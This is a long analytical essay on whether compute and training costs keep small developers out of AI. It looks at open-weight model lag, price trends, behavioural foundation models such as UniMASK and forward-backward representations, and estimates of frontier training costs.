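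Fogelson and colleagues prove that fixed-budget models eventually catch up on any measure with an upper limit, such as the share of exam questions answered correctly. On a measure that has no limit and behaves smoothly enough, they catch up only if the measure grows more slowly than $\log \log C$. A millionfold increase in $C$, from $10^{20}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP, raises $\log \log C$ only from 3.83 to 4.09.

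They give the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right each time. The agent's success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible and keeps gaining from larger models. In a stylised projection that starts with GPT-4 in 2023, the fixed-budget model follows the leader's path at about 55% of its speed. If the length of task that the leader can complete doubles every seven months, then after ten years the leader will complete tasks about 200 times as long as the fixed-budget model can.

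Sequential decision problems differ in how much they reward a better model. A cheap model can match any other in a four-by-four maze, but for a robot meant to work in a warehouse for weeks without help, each further reduction in the error rate still has value.

*Meek Models* already contains part of this objection. When Gundlach and colleagues modelled tasks that need several correct exam answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasted longer. They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. With a 5% risk of error, their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak and 30 in year ten. The models become harder to tell apart, but 30 tokens is only the length of a long sentence, so a gap of 0.09 is not negligible.

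Competition can make even a tiny lead valuable. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores best, the leader gets it however narrow the margin. In chess, any cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so more computing power adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people. But a slightly stronger engine still has an advantage against other engines, at least until they approach perfect play.

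Gundlach and colleagues are least sure about new training methods. Their formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can teach skills that the text does not contain, so the floor of 1.7 may be a poor guide to where progress ends. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its general index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed labs might pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback, which would strengthen the data feedback loop.

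### Does everyone benefit from better algorithms?

The forecast also assumes that small developers gain as much from better algorithms as large ones do. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with and without various innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and together all the innovations they tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

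The exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The 2.8 in *Meek Models* comes from a study that estimated a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues think the gain at a very small scale of $10^{16}$ FLOP could be only about 20-fold over ten years, or 1.35-fold a year.

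Suppose the small developer gets 1.35 while the leader keeps 2.8. The gap then peaks after 4.6 years at 0.41, twice the original height, and is still 0.30 in year ten. This case is pessimistic, since even at the start 1,000 dollars bought 10,000 times $10^{16}$ FLOP. The gap still closes eventually, because Fogelson and colleagues' result requires only some shared progress, but a small developer might have to wait decades.

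*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because budgets were growing. If so, slower growth in spending could shift their attention to methods that help small models.

Developers also keep some methods to themselves. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models from 2022 to 2025. Training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Below the frontier, algorithms mattered more, and the least compute any major developer used to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to such savings, so a newcomer can count on only part of them. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

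These findings support a narrower version of the argument. Performance that is impressive today will soon take little compute to reach, but matching the best model available then will still take a great deal.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models offer a more practical test of how long a lead lasts. For each major open release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks back to the first day when a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as well on an Artificial Analysis index.

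On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka found lags of roughly two to six months at launch for several flagship releases since 2024, with no steady decline: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The true lag may be longer, since labs may have had better unreleased models.

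Other estimates vary with the test. Epoch AI put open models' average lag on its general index at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For skill in cyberattack and defence, its estimate in October 2026 was six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post that compares 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions nobody can download. One explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests, on purpose or by accident. If so, the headline figures understate how far open models lag.

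A trend in a single index can also be misleading. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend line of one index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Yet in the paper's average of 18 benchmarks, the lag had stayed just under five months throughout. On the predicted date, Raschka's measure still showed a lag of three months.

A constant lag means that open models are keeping pace with closed ones but not catching up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail by 4.4 months in the length of software task they can complete, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. When the best closed model can do a twelve-hour task, an open one can do a task of about seven hours. If the ratio stays the same, the difference in hours grows as tasks get longer. But Mozilla also finds that the length of task that models can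 complete is doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models may be gaining on this measure.

### Who trains the open models?

Open-weight models are not meek in the sense of the paper, because their developers' budgets are large and growing. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many of them:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) |
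|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

The paper's hardware trend implies that 1,000 dollars would buy about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP by early 2026. Training Kimi K2.5 took nearly 3,000 times that. University groups and small firms cannot train such models with their own resources, and some of the companies that can are already very large, including Amazon and Alibaba, which both own big cloud businesses.

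Still, these developers need much less compute than the leaders. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure it labels speculative. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index with about an eleventh of the compute. If shared algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed 2.8-fold a year, it would explain a saving of less than twofold in that time. The rest may come from Moonshot's own methods, from training on the outputs of stronger models, or from errors in the estimates.

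*How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open models and found that only 23 beat every earlier open model. Use of open models is also "brutally concentrated", according to Interconnects, even though many more organisations offer them than offer leading closed models.

### The price of a fixed capability

The strongest evidence that the lead erodes is the fall in prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost between $1 and $4 in two years.

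This estimate is lower than many earlier ones because it counts the whole cost of a test, not just the price per token. Newer models often cost less per token but use many more tokens to reason before they answer. On the science test, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly reduction to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

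By contrast, the cost of running the top model on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the top models became larger and reasoned for longer. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if this continues, only users with large budgets may be able to afford the best AI.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds a similar split in the price per token. The price halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but flagship prices followed no such trend. These declines are slower than those in *The Price of Progress*, partly because Du tracks prices within each product class, and an economy model in 2026 can do more than one in 2024.

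Open-weight models help keep prices down because any cloud company can host them, so none can charge much more than its costs. By late 2025 they offered most of the best deals at low and medium prices, while closed models had the highest scores. Some users can also run open-weight models on their own hardware instead of in the cloud. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

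### Do downloadable weights spread development or only use?

Downloadable weights let more people use and adapt a model. But training a comparable one takes compute, training data and code, and few releases include the data and code.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for models whose developers release the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can replicate or modify the whole process. Examples include OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Pythia from EleutherAI. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are only open-weight. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

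This leaves most outside developers dependent on the next release. If Moonshot or Amazon stopped publishing weights, very few outsiders could train a successor, and the last version would soon fall behind the frontier.

Wider access also makes AI harder to govern. In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", when only a few organisations have powerful models and regulators can focus on those organisations. Trusted developers can use that time to work out safety procedures, though the window also lets a small group gather power. It may be short. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly 1,000 dollars each. Rules based on training compute may not help much, because all five open models in the table above were trained with less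 than 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union's rules for the largest models begin.

Development can spread further when a public body pays for the compute. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national language model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Another team with access to a supercomputer could in principle repeat or change every step.

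## The case that small environment-specific models keep development open

Many developers don't need a general-purpose model. A company whose robots carry boxes around one warehouse needs only a model of that warehouse. A model of a single environment can have a tiny network, learn from a modest set of records and train on machines that a university group or small firm already owns. The cost of entry then depends on how hard the environment is to model, and it doesn't rise when the largest developers spend more.

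This does not hold for every environment. DeepMind's AlphaZero played only board games but took enormous computing power to train. The argument also weakens if each new task requires a new model, because the company would have to start again whenever it wanted its robots to do something else. UniMASK and a later family of methods called behavioural foundation models are meant to avoid this by letting developers train one model for an environment and then use it for new tasks with little extra work.

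### Tasks as gaps in a sequence

Carroll and colleagues took UniMASK's training method from BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words. UniMASK treats a trajectory as a sentence whose tokens are the states and actions in order, plus the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end. A *mask* hides some of these tokens, and the network predicts some or all of the hidden ones.

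The mask determines the task. The table shows a short trajectory in which a robot starts in state $s_0$, takes action $a_0$, arrives in $s_1$, and so on. A dash marks a token that is neither an input to the network nor a prediction target.

| Task | $s_0$ | $a_0$ | $s_1$ | $a_1$ | $s_2$ | $a_2$ | $s_3$ | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | shown | shown | shown | predict | – | – | – | – |
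| Goal-reaching | shown | shown | shown | predict | – | – | shown | – |
| Reward conditioning | shown | shown | shown | predict | – | – | – | shown |
| Predicting the future | shown | shown | shown | predict | predict | predict | predict | – |
| Reconstructing the past | predict | predict | predict | predict | shown | shown | shown | – |
| Forward dynamics | – | – | shown | shown | predict | – | – | – |

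In behavioural cloning, the network predicts what the recorded agent would do next. Given the final state as well, it predicts the next action on a trip that ends there, so a user can send the robot to a chosen place by entering that place as the final state. Reward conditioning works the same way, except that the user enters a high return instead of a destination, which makes it a simple form of offline reinforcement learning. With the forward-dynamics mask, the network predicts the result of a move, so it acts as a small simulator.

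The network has to read the sequence in both directions, as BERT does, because a goal at the end must influence an action near the beginning. A GPT-style model normally reads only from left to right.

Carroll and colleagues used random masking, an alternative to training a separate network for each mask. For each piece of a trajectory, the training program draws a probability $p$ between 0 and 1 and hides each state and action with that probability. It hides the return-to-go half the time.

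Drawing a new $p$ each time matters because many useful tasks hide nearly everything or nearly nothing. A ten-step trajectory has 20 states and actions. If $p$ were always 0.5, the program would hide two or fewer of them in only about one in 5,000 trajectories. When it draws $p$ at random, every number of hidden tokens from 0 to 20 is equally likely, so it hides two or fewer in one in seven trajectories.

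A ten-step trajectory allows about 2.1 million masks, so the network will rarely have trained on the exact one a user wants. In the four-by-four maze, a single network still handled every task in the table and could also steer the agent through chosen cells at chosen times. To improve it for a particular task, Carroll and colleagues then fine-tuned it on that task's mask alone.

### What UniMASK achieved in two mazes

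In the four-by-four maze, the networks learned from 500 recorded trajectories of a simulated agent that usually made the best move. Carroll and colleagues measured how well each network predicted hidden tokens in new trajectories. On half of the tasks, the randomly masked network beat networks that were each trained for a single task. After fine-tuning, it beat them on every task except behavioural cloning. The ranking stayed much the same when the networks learned from 50 or 1,000 trajectories.

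So even someone who cares about only one task can gain from training on many tasks in the same environment. But a network trained on a mixture of the named tasks did worse on almost all of them than the randomly masked network, so variety alone does not explain the gain.

The second test, Maze2D, is harder. The agent pushes a small object through a larger maze for 200 steps, with continuous positions and forces instead of cells and four moves. Carroll and colleagues removed the object's velocity from the data, so the networks had to infer it from recent positions. They recorded 1,000 imperfect demonstrations and gave the networks the last 5 or 10 steps as context. The reward is the distance covered towards the goal, and each score is the average reward over 1,000 attempts.

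| Model | Cloning, context 5 | Reward conditioning, context 5 | Cloning, context 10 | Reward conditioning, context 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMASK, single task | 2.66 | 2.64 | 2.47 | 2.41 |
| UniMASK, random masking only | 2.19 | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2.31 |
| UniMASK, random masking and fine-tuning | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.55 | 2.61 |
| GPT-style baseline, single task | 2.66 | 2.32 | 2.74 | 2.73 |

With a context length of 5, random masking and fine-tuning raised the reward-conditioning score from 2.64 to 2.73, or about 3%, but made no real difference to behavior cloning. With a context length of 10, the improvement over single-task UniMASK was larger, but the GPT-style baseline still scored higher, 2.73 to 2.61, without any broad training. Carroll and colleagues suspect that BERT-style networks are bad at generating longer sequences, and they suggest combining random masking with a GPT-style design.

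The second row counts against the idea of one model that does everything in an environment. Without fine-tuning, the randomly masked network scored about a sixth lower than the single-task one on reward conditioning with a context of 5. The good results came from a separate fine-tuned copy for each task. Fine-tuning a copy took at most 600 passes through the data, compared with 2,000 for training a new model, but every task still needs its own training run.

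The networks had two to four layers and at most a few million parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's. One Maze2D training run took about four hours on the eight-processor server, which could handle more than 20 runs at once, so the whole set took around ten hours. Better design also improved results considerably without extra hardware. Carroll and colleagues built the GPT-style baseline by changing how an earlier model, the Decision Transformer, encodes time and return. The change raised the model's reward-conditioning score with a context of 10 from 1.70 to 2.73.

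However, the researchers did not test a large general model in either maze, or compare UniMASK with the specialised methods that others had built for single tasks such as goal-reaching. Their experiments therefore show that a laboratory can train a working model for one environment, but not that anyone with access to a large model should prefer the small one.

### A policy for any reward

UniMASK's reward conditioning works only for the reward used to label the training data. If the warehouse company later decides that robots should keep out of the loading bay, the recorded returns won't reflect that rule. Someone then has to calculate new returns and retrain the model.

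Behavioural foundation models are meant to remove this step. A developer trains one in a single environment without rewards, and a user can then specify any reward in that environment and immediately get a policy for it. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that if practicality didn't matter, a developer could simply list every possible reward and learn the best policy for each. A usable method has to exploit what tasks have in common. For example, a robot that can get from the shelves to the door and from the door to the lift has already learned most of what it needs to get from the shelves to the lift.

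The method they favour, called *forward-backward representations*, starts from the *successor measure*. This measures how much the robot will visit each state $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$, with later visits counting for less:

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s') = \sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1}=s' \mid s,a,\pi)$$

The successor measure depends on how the environment works and how the robot behaves, but not on any reward. Once it is known, the expected return for any reward $r$ is a simple sum:

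$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\,r(s')$$

A complete table of $M$ would be far too large for most environments, and it would need a separate version for every policy. The method therefore approximates it with two neural networks that each produce a short list of numbers:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

The forward network $F$ describes where an action leads. The backward network $B$ describes a state as a destination, and $\rho(s')$ is that state's share of the training data. The *task vector* $z$ is another short list of numbers, and it tells the robot what to do. To turn a reward into a task vector, the user multiplies the reward in each recorded state by that state's $B$ and takes the average:

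$$z = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[\,r(s)B(s)\,]$$

In each state, the robot then takes the action with the highest score $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$. If the approximation is exact, this policy is optimal for the reward the user chose.

### A worked example with three cells

Imagine a corridor with cells 1, 2 and 3 in a row. A robot can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Let $\gamma$ be 0.5, and let the training data contain each cell equally often, so that $\rho$ is one third. With so few states, the method can be exact:

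$$B(1)=(3,0,0), \quad B(2)=(0,3,0), \quad B(3)=(0,0,3)$$

The task vector is then just the list of rewards in the three cells, and $F$ is the list of discounted visits to them.

First, let only cell 3 have a reward, of 1. Averaging reward times $B$ over the three cells gives

$$z = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(0\cdot B(1) + 0\cdot B(2) + 1\cdot B(3)\big) = (0,0,1)$$

Suppose the robot is in cell 2. If it moves right, it reaches cell 3 immediately and stays there, so its discounted visits to that cell add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. $F$ is then (0, 0, 2) and the score is 2. If it moves left, it visits cell 1, goes back through cell 2, and then stays in cell 3, so $F$ is (1, 0.5, 0.5) and the score is 0.5. The robot moves right because that score is higher.

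The user then changes the task. Cell 1 gets a charging point worth 1 per step and cell 3 a delivery point worth 1.5, so the new task vector is (1, 0, 1.5). The scores become:

| Cell | Action | $F(s,a,z)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left (stay) | (2, 0, 0) | **2** |
| 1 | right | (0, 1, 1) | 1.5 |
| 2 | left | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | right | (0, 0, 2) | **3** |
| 3 | left | (0, 1, 1) | 1.5 |
| 3 | right (stay) | (0, 0, 2) | **3** |

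A robot in cell 1 now stays at the charging point, because the better reward in cell 3 is not worth the delay. From cell 2 it goes to cell 3. This change in behaviour required only a new $z$, with no further training.

The value of $F$ for moving left from cell 2 has changed from (1, 0.5, 0.5) to (2, 0, 0), because under the new policy the robot stays in cell 1 instead of turning back. This is why $F$ needs $z$ as an input, and why training has to cover many task vectors.

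Training relies on the consistency rule that the visits following a move equal one visit to the next state plus $\gamma$ times the visits that follow from there. In the corridor, a move right from cell 1 gives one visit to cell 2 plus half of (0, 0, 2), or (0, 1, 1), as in the table. The training program draws random task vectors and adjusts $F$ and $B$ until the two sides of this rule roughly agree for the recorded moves. It needs only records of a state, an action and the next state.

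Larger environments allow a lot of compression, unlike the three-cell example, which uses three numbers for three cells. Touati and colleagues give the example of a ring of $n$ cells, where a closely related method needs only two numbers per cell, a sine and a cosine, to find the best route to any cell. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, four numbers are enough for 10,000 destinations. They used 50 numbers for their simulated robots.

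Because the method compresses rewards into 50 numbers, it can represent only some of them exactly and has to approximate the rest. A reward for touching one precise point may become a reward for being near it, an effect researchers call reward blurring.

### How good the resulting policies are

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with ten related methods on 13 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged robot. For most tasks, the forward-backward model received 10,000 sample states with their rewards and produced a policy without further training. On average, it scored 81% as high as a standard method trained separately for each task on the same data. With the best of three datasets, it reached 85%.

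The gap narrowed the following year, when Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024) changed the method in two ways in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*. They borrowed advantage weighting from offline reinforcement learning, so the policy learns mainly from recorded actions that seem better than its usual choice. To reduce blurring, they also let the task vector describe a task in stages. Its first few numbers might place a target in the top left corner, and later numbers then apply to features specific to that corner.

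They tested the result on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data, against methods trained for each task with full access to its rewards. The totals below cover nine datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping.

| Method | Rewards in training? | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | yes | 692.6 |
| XQL | yes | 752.9 |
| Forward-backward, unmodified | no | 201.3 |
| Forward-backward with advantage weighting | no | 696.2 |
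| Forward-backward with both changes | no | 719.5 |

The unmodified method's nine scores add up to 201.3. Cetin and colleagues report the total as 22.3, which is roughly the average. With either figure, advantage weighting accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The staged task vector added 23 points, which is within the margin of error, although it helped more when a simulated arm had to reach precise positions.

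A total of 719.5 without rewards was a strong result for 2024, but it is weaker evidence of flexibility than it seems. Most D4RL datasets come from agents that were trying to do one task, so the data are already skewed towards the behaviour that the test rewards. Cetin and colleagues also tuned some settings for each environment, as the developers of the competing methods had done.

The benchmark may be too easy. Carroll and colleagues considered the same kind of D4RL locomotion data for UniMASK but rejected it, partly because a simple network that memorised a single trajectory scored fairly well. They therefore modified Maze2D to use random starting points and goals, which make memorising useless. On two D4RL datasets where a robot arm works in a kitchen, the improved forward-backward model scored 52.5 and 53.5, well below XQL's 73.7 and 62.5.

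A better test of flexibility uses tasks that the data wasn't collected for. Cetin and colleagues pooled records from agents that had learned a few standard tasks, such as walking and running, and then tested their model on others, such as flipping or bouncing. Both improved versions did well overall on the new tasks. The unmodified method scored close to zero on a simulated humanoid.

### When the environment changes

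A model built for one environment is useful only while that environment stays roughly the same, but floors get slippery, motors wear out and people move shelves.

Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, showed how the standard method fails. They used it to train a model on data from several mazes with doors in different places, without identifying the maze. From the same cell, the best move might be up in one maze and right in another. The model averaged over the futures from the different mazes and produced a policy that suited none of them and sometimes directed the agent through walls.

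The solution adds a second network that reads a short record of random movement in the current maze and summarises how that maze works. The forward network takes this summary as an extra input. An improved version also samples task vectors close to the summary during training, so that policies for different mazes interfere less with each other.

In four-room mazes not used in training, the standard method reached the goal 15% of the time, the first new version 40% and the improved version 61%. Bobrin and colleagues also tried giving the model a label for each training maze. It then succeeded 90% of the time in those mazes but only 10% of the time in new ones, because a label doesn't help in a maze that wasn't part of training.

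This solution requires data from many variants of the environment, with performance improving up to about 25 layouts, but a small company might have only one warehouse. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) therefore left the trained model alone and changed how it chooses a task vector. In their setting, the user demonstrates a task instead of writing down a reward. The standard approach picks the vector whose policy best imitates the demonstration on average. They pick the vector whose policy does best in the worst case, allowing for changed conditions that make some situations more common than they were in the demonstration.

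In a simplified example, a demonstration takes place on flat ground 90% of the time and on a slope 10% of the time. Policy A has an imitation error of 1 on flat ground and 5 on the slope, while policy B has errors of 1.5 and 2. Under the original conditions, A is slightly better, with an average error of 1.4 against 1.55. But if the slope could come up as much as 30% of the time, A's worst-case average is 2.2 and B's is 1.65, so the cautious method selects B.

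Agrawal and colleagues tested this on three simulated bodies by increasing gravity, doubling body mass, stiffening joints or softening the ground. The cautious methods usually kept more of their performance as the changes grew, but did modestly worse under the original conditions. Every method collapsed when the researchers restricted the motor commands too severely.

The comparison with methods that train separately for each task is less convincing. The competing methods had to imitate expert demonstrations generated by a behavioural foundation model, whose own policies could probably match the expert almost exactly. Human demonstrations would be a fairer test.

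### A model that controls a real humanoid

Most of this evidence comes from simulation, but some recent work uses physical robots. In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used forward-backward representations to train a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The team, from several Chinese universities and a group called RoboPartyLab, trained the controller by trial and error on varied simulated terrain and then ran it on the real robot without further training.

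The controller separates what the robot should do from how it does it. The backward network receives information about the robot's body but none about the ground, so "raise an arm" produces the same task vector on stairs as on a flat floor. The policy also receives depth-camera images, which it uses to adjust the robot's steps, posture and footholds. Developers therefore don't have to record every movement on every kind of terrain. Wang and colleagues used just 40 recorded motion sequences, all on flat ground.

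With the task vector alone, the robot could keep up a walking motion while drifting off course or stepping in place in front of an obstacle. Wang and colleagues added explicit instructions for heading and speed to prevent this. The finished policy can follow recorded movements, reach a target pose, act on a reward, recover from falls and respond to a remote operator.

The controller works on many kinds of terrain but only for one type of robot body, so whether it counts as an environment-specific model depends on how broadly the term is defined. It shows that "one environment" can be broad enough for a model to be useful outside a laboratory, at least when developers can simulate the variations.

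### Hardware and data

The reported training runs are small compared with those of the open-weight language models in the previous section. The table gives their size in processor-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they ran.

| Work | What the model controls | Hardware | Time | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, all Maze2D runs | object in a maze | 8 RTX A4000 | about 10 hours | about 80 |
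| Bobrin and colleagues | agents in mazes, a walking "ant" | 1 RTX 4090 | about 1 hour | about 1 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | simulated two- and four-legged robots | 1 Quadro P5000 | about 14 hours | about 14 |
| Wang and colleagues | humanoid robot | 8 H200 | about 10 hours | about 80 |

The RTX 4090 is a consumer gaming card, and the Quadro P5000 was already an old workstation card in 2026. The H200 is a far more powerful data-centre chip. Few university groups would buy eight of them, but they could rent them. At an assumed price of four dollars per chip per hour, the humanoid run would cost 320 dollars. These figures exclude failed attempts, the search for good settings and the researchers' time, so a whole project costs many times more than its final run. Even so, the need for computing power would clearly not stop a small firm from training a model like these.

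Reusing the behavioural foundation model saves further time when there are three or more tasks. After 14 hours of initial training, Agrawal and colleagues' more thorough method needs about ten minutes for each new task. The faster of the two single-task methods they tested takes 5 hours and 23 minutes per task. For two tasks, separate training is still quicker, at just under 11 hours against a little over 14.

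Data are a bigger obstacle. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' tests, a model trained on 100,000 recorded steps gave erratic results, which began to settle with 500,000 steps and became consistent with a million. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would need about 28 hours of continuous movement to record a million steps. That is feasible for a small firm if the robot can move safely, but the humanoid controller used 192 million steps of simulated practice. At 50 steps a second, one physical robot would need 44 days without a break to record that many, so a team without a good simulator could not have trained the controller.

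The content of the records matters as much as their number. Behavioural foundation models can learn from aimless exploration, which helps newcomers who lack expert demonstrations or an established company's logs. For the simulated humanoid, though, Cetin and colleagues found that exploration alone did not discover enough useful movements, so they needed records from agents that had already learned to do something. No method of this kind can reliably perform a task that differs too much from anything in its data.

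### One model for each environment

Developers who use small models also have to build a new one for every environment. This may not matter to a firm with a single type of robot, but a supplier with a hundred customers in a hundred different buildings has to collect data for, train, test and maintain a hundred models. Economies of scope favour a general model for that supplier.

Bobrin and colleagues consider separate training "infeasible" for Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of data from 22 different robot bodies. Their own figures suggest the computing would be feasible, since training 22 models at one hour each would take less than a day on a gaming graphics card. But their test environments were very simple. In their mazes, the model saw only the agent's coordinates, while a real robot arm may have to work from camera images and handle objects it has never touched. The maze experiments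 don't show how much computing power that would take.

The environments in most of these studies were also unusually orderly. Touati and colleagues tested only environments where an action in a given state always has the same result. Cetin and colleagues also used environments without random noise, where the current state contains everything the robot needs to know. A warehouse where people walk about and boxes slip meets neither condition. Wang and colleagues' robot had to cope with imperfect sensors on real ground, but moving over terrain is easier to simulate than sharing a workplace with people.

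## How high the compute and cost barriers are

A university group can afford the hardware for a small decision model, but almost nobody can afford a frontier model. Anyone who argues that costs shut people out of AI therefore has to specify which activity they mean. The table gives rough cost estimates for four activities in late 2026, counting only computing power.

| Activity | Computing cost (dollars) | Who can usually pay |
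|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 0.6–4.3 billion for the final run alone | A few very large or heavily backed companies |
| Training a smaller model | A few hundred for a robot controller, 7–33 million for a leading open-weight language model | University groups at the low end, well-funded companies at the high end |
| Adapting an open-weight model | 6–24,000 | Most universities and firms |
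| Using a model | Under a cent for a short answer, about 1,000 for a long and difficult job | Almost anyone, for easy tasks |

### How to estimate the cost of a training run

Developers rarely publish what they spend on a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) did this in three ways in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*.

Their preferred method starts from wear on the hardware. A developer can use its chips again after a training run, so charging their full price to one model would overstate the cost. But the chips lose value during the run because newer ones offer more computing for the same money. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year. They took the price of the chips, added the servers and network around them, and charged each model for the value lost while it was training:

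$$\text{cost of wear} \approx V \times \frac{h}{8760} \times 0.32$$

Here $V$ is the value of one chip plus its share of the other equipment when training starts, $h$ is the number of chip-hours, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value at the start of the run. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips worth 40,000 dollars each. The equipment is worth 400 million dollars, and the run uses up about 32 million dollars of that value. Electricity is counted separately and costs much less.

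On this basis, the final training run of GPT-4 cost $40 million and that of Gemini Ultra $30 million. But buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million. The larger figure is the better guide for a newcomer that wants to own its machines, because it must buy them before it has a model to sell.

The second method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting chips from a cloud company. Its estimates are about twice as high on average, partly because large developers own their chips or negotiate lower prices. This difference probably explains some of the gap between the 30 million dollar figure for Gemini Ultra and the 130 million that Korinek and Vipra cite for the same model. Google also designs its own chips and pays less for them than a customer would.

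The third method adds the cost of experiments and research staff. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models because it required estimating how much time each listed contributor had spent on the project. When staff pay included company shares, it made up 29–49% of the total cost, while hardware made up 47–64% and energy 2–6%. GPT-3 had 25 listed contributors and GPT-4 had 284, so a university given free chips would still need to find the staff for such projects.

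### How fast the cost is rising

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Their sample was 41 models that were each among the ten most compute-intensive when released.

Later estimates are higher. In *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, Cottier and Rahman (2024) reported a rate equivalent to 2.8-fold a year. By November 2026 Epoch AI put the rate at 3.5-fold, close to the 3.4-fold implied by its figures for training compute and chip performance per dollar. The estimate also depends on which models are included. When Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on Google's chips, whose cost is uncertain, their own estimate rose to about 3-fold a year.

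These differences compound quickly. The next table starts from GPT-4's 40 million dollars in March 2023 and extends each trend to December 2026.

| Yearly growth | Estimate from | Implied cost of the most expensive final run (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | Cottier and colleagues | 1.0 billion |
| 2.8-fold | Cottier and Rahman | 1.9 billion |
| 3.5-fold | Epoch AI | 4.3 billion |

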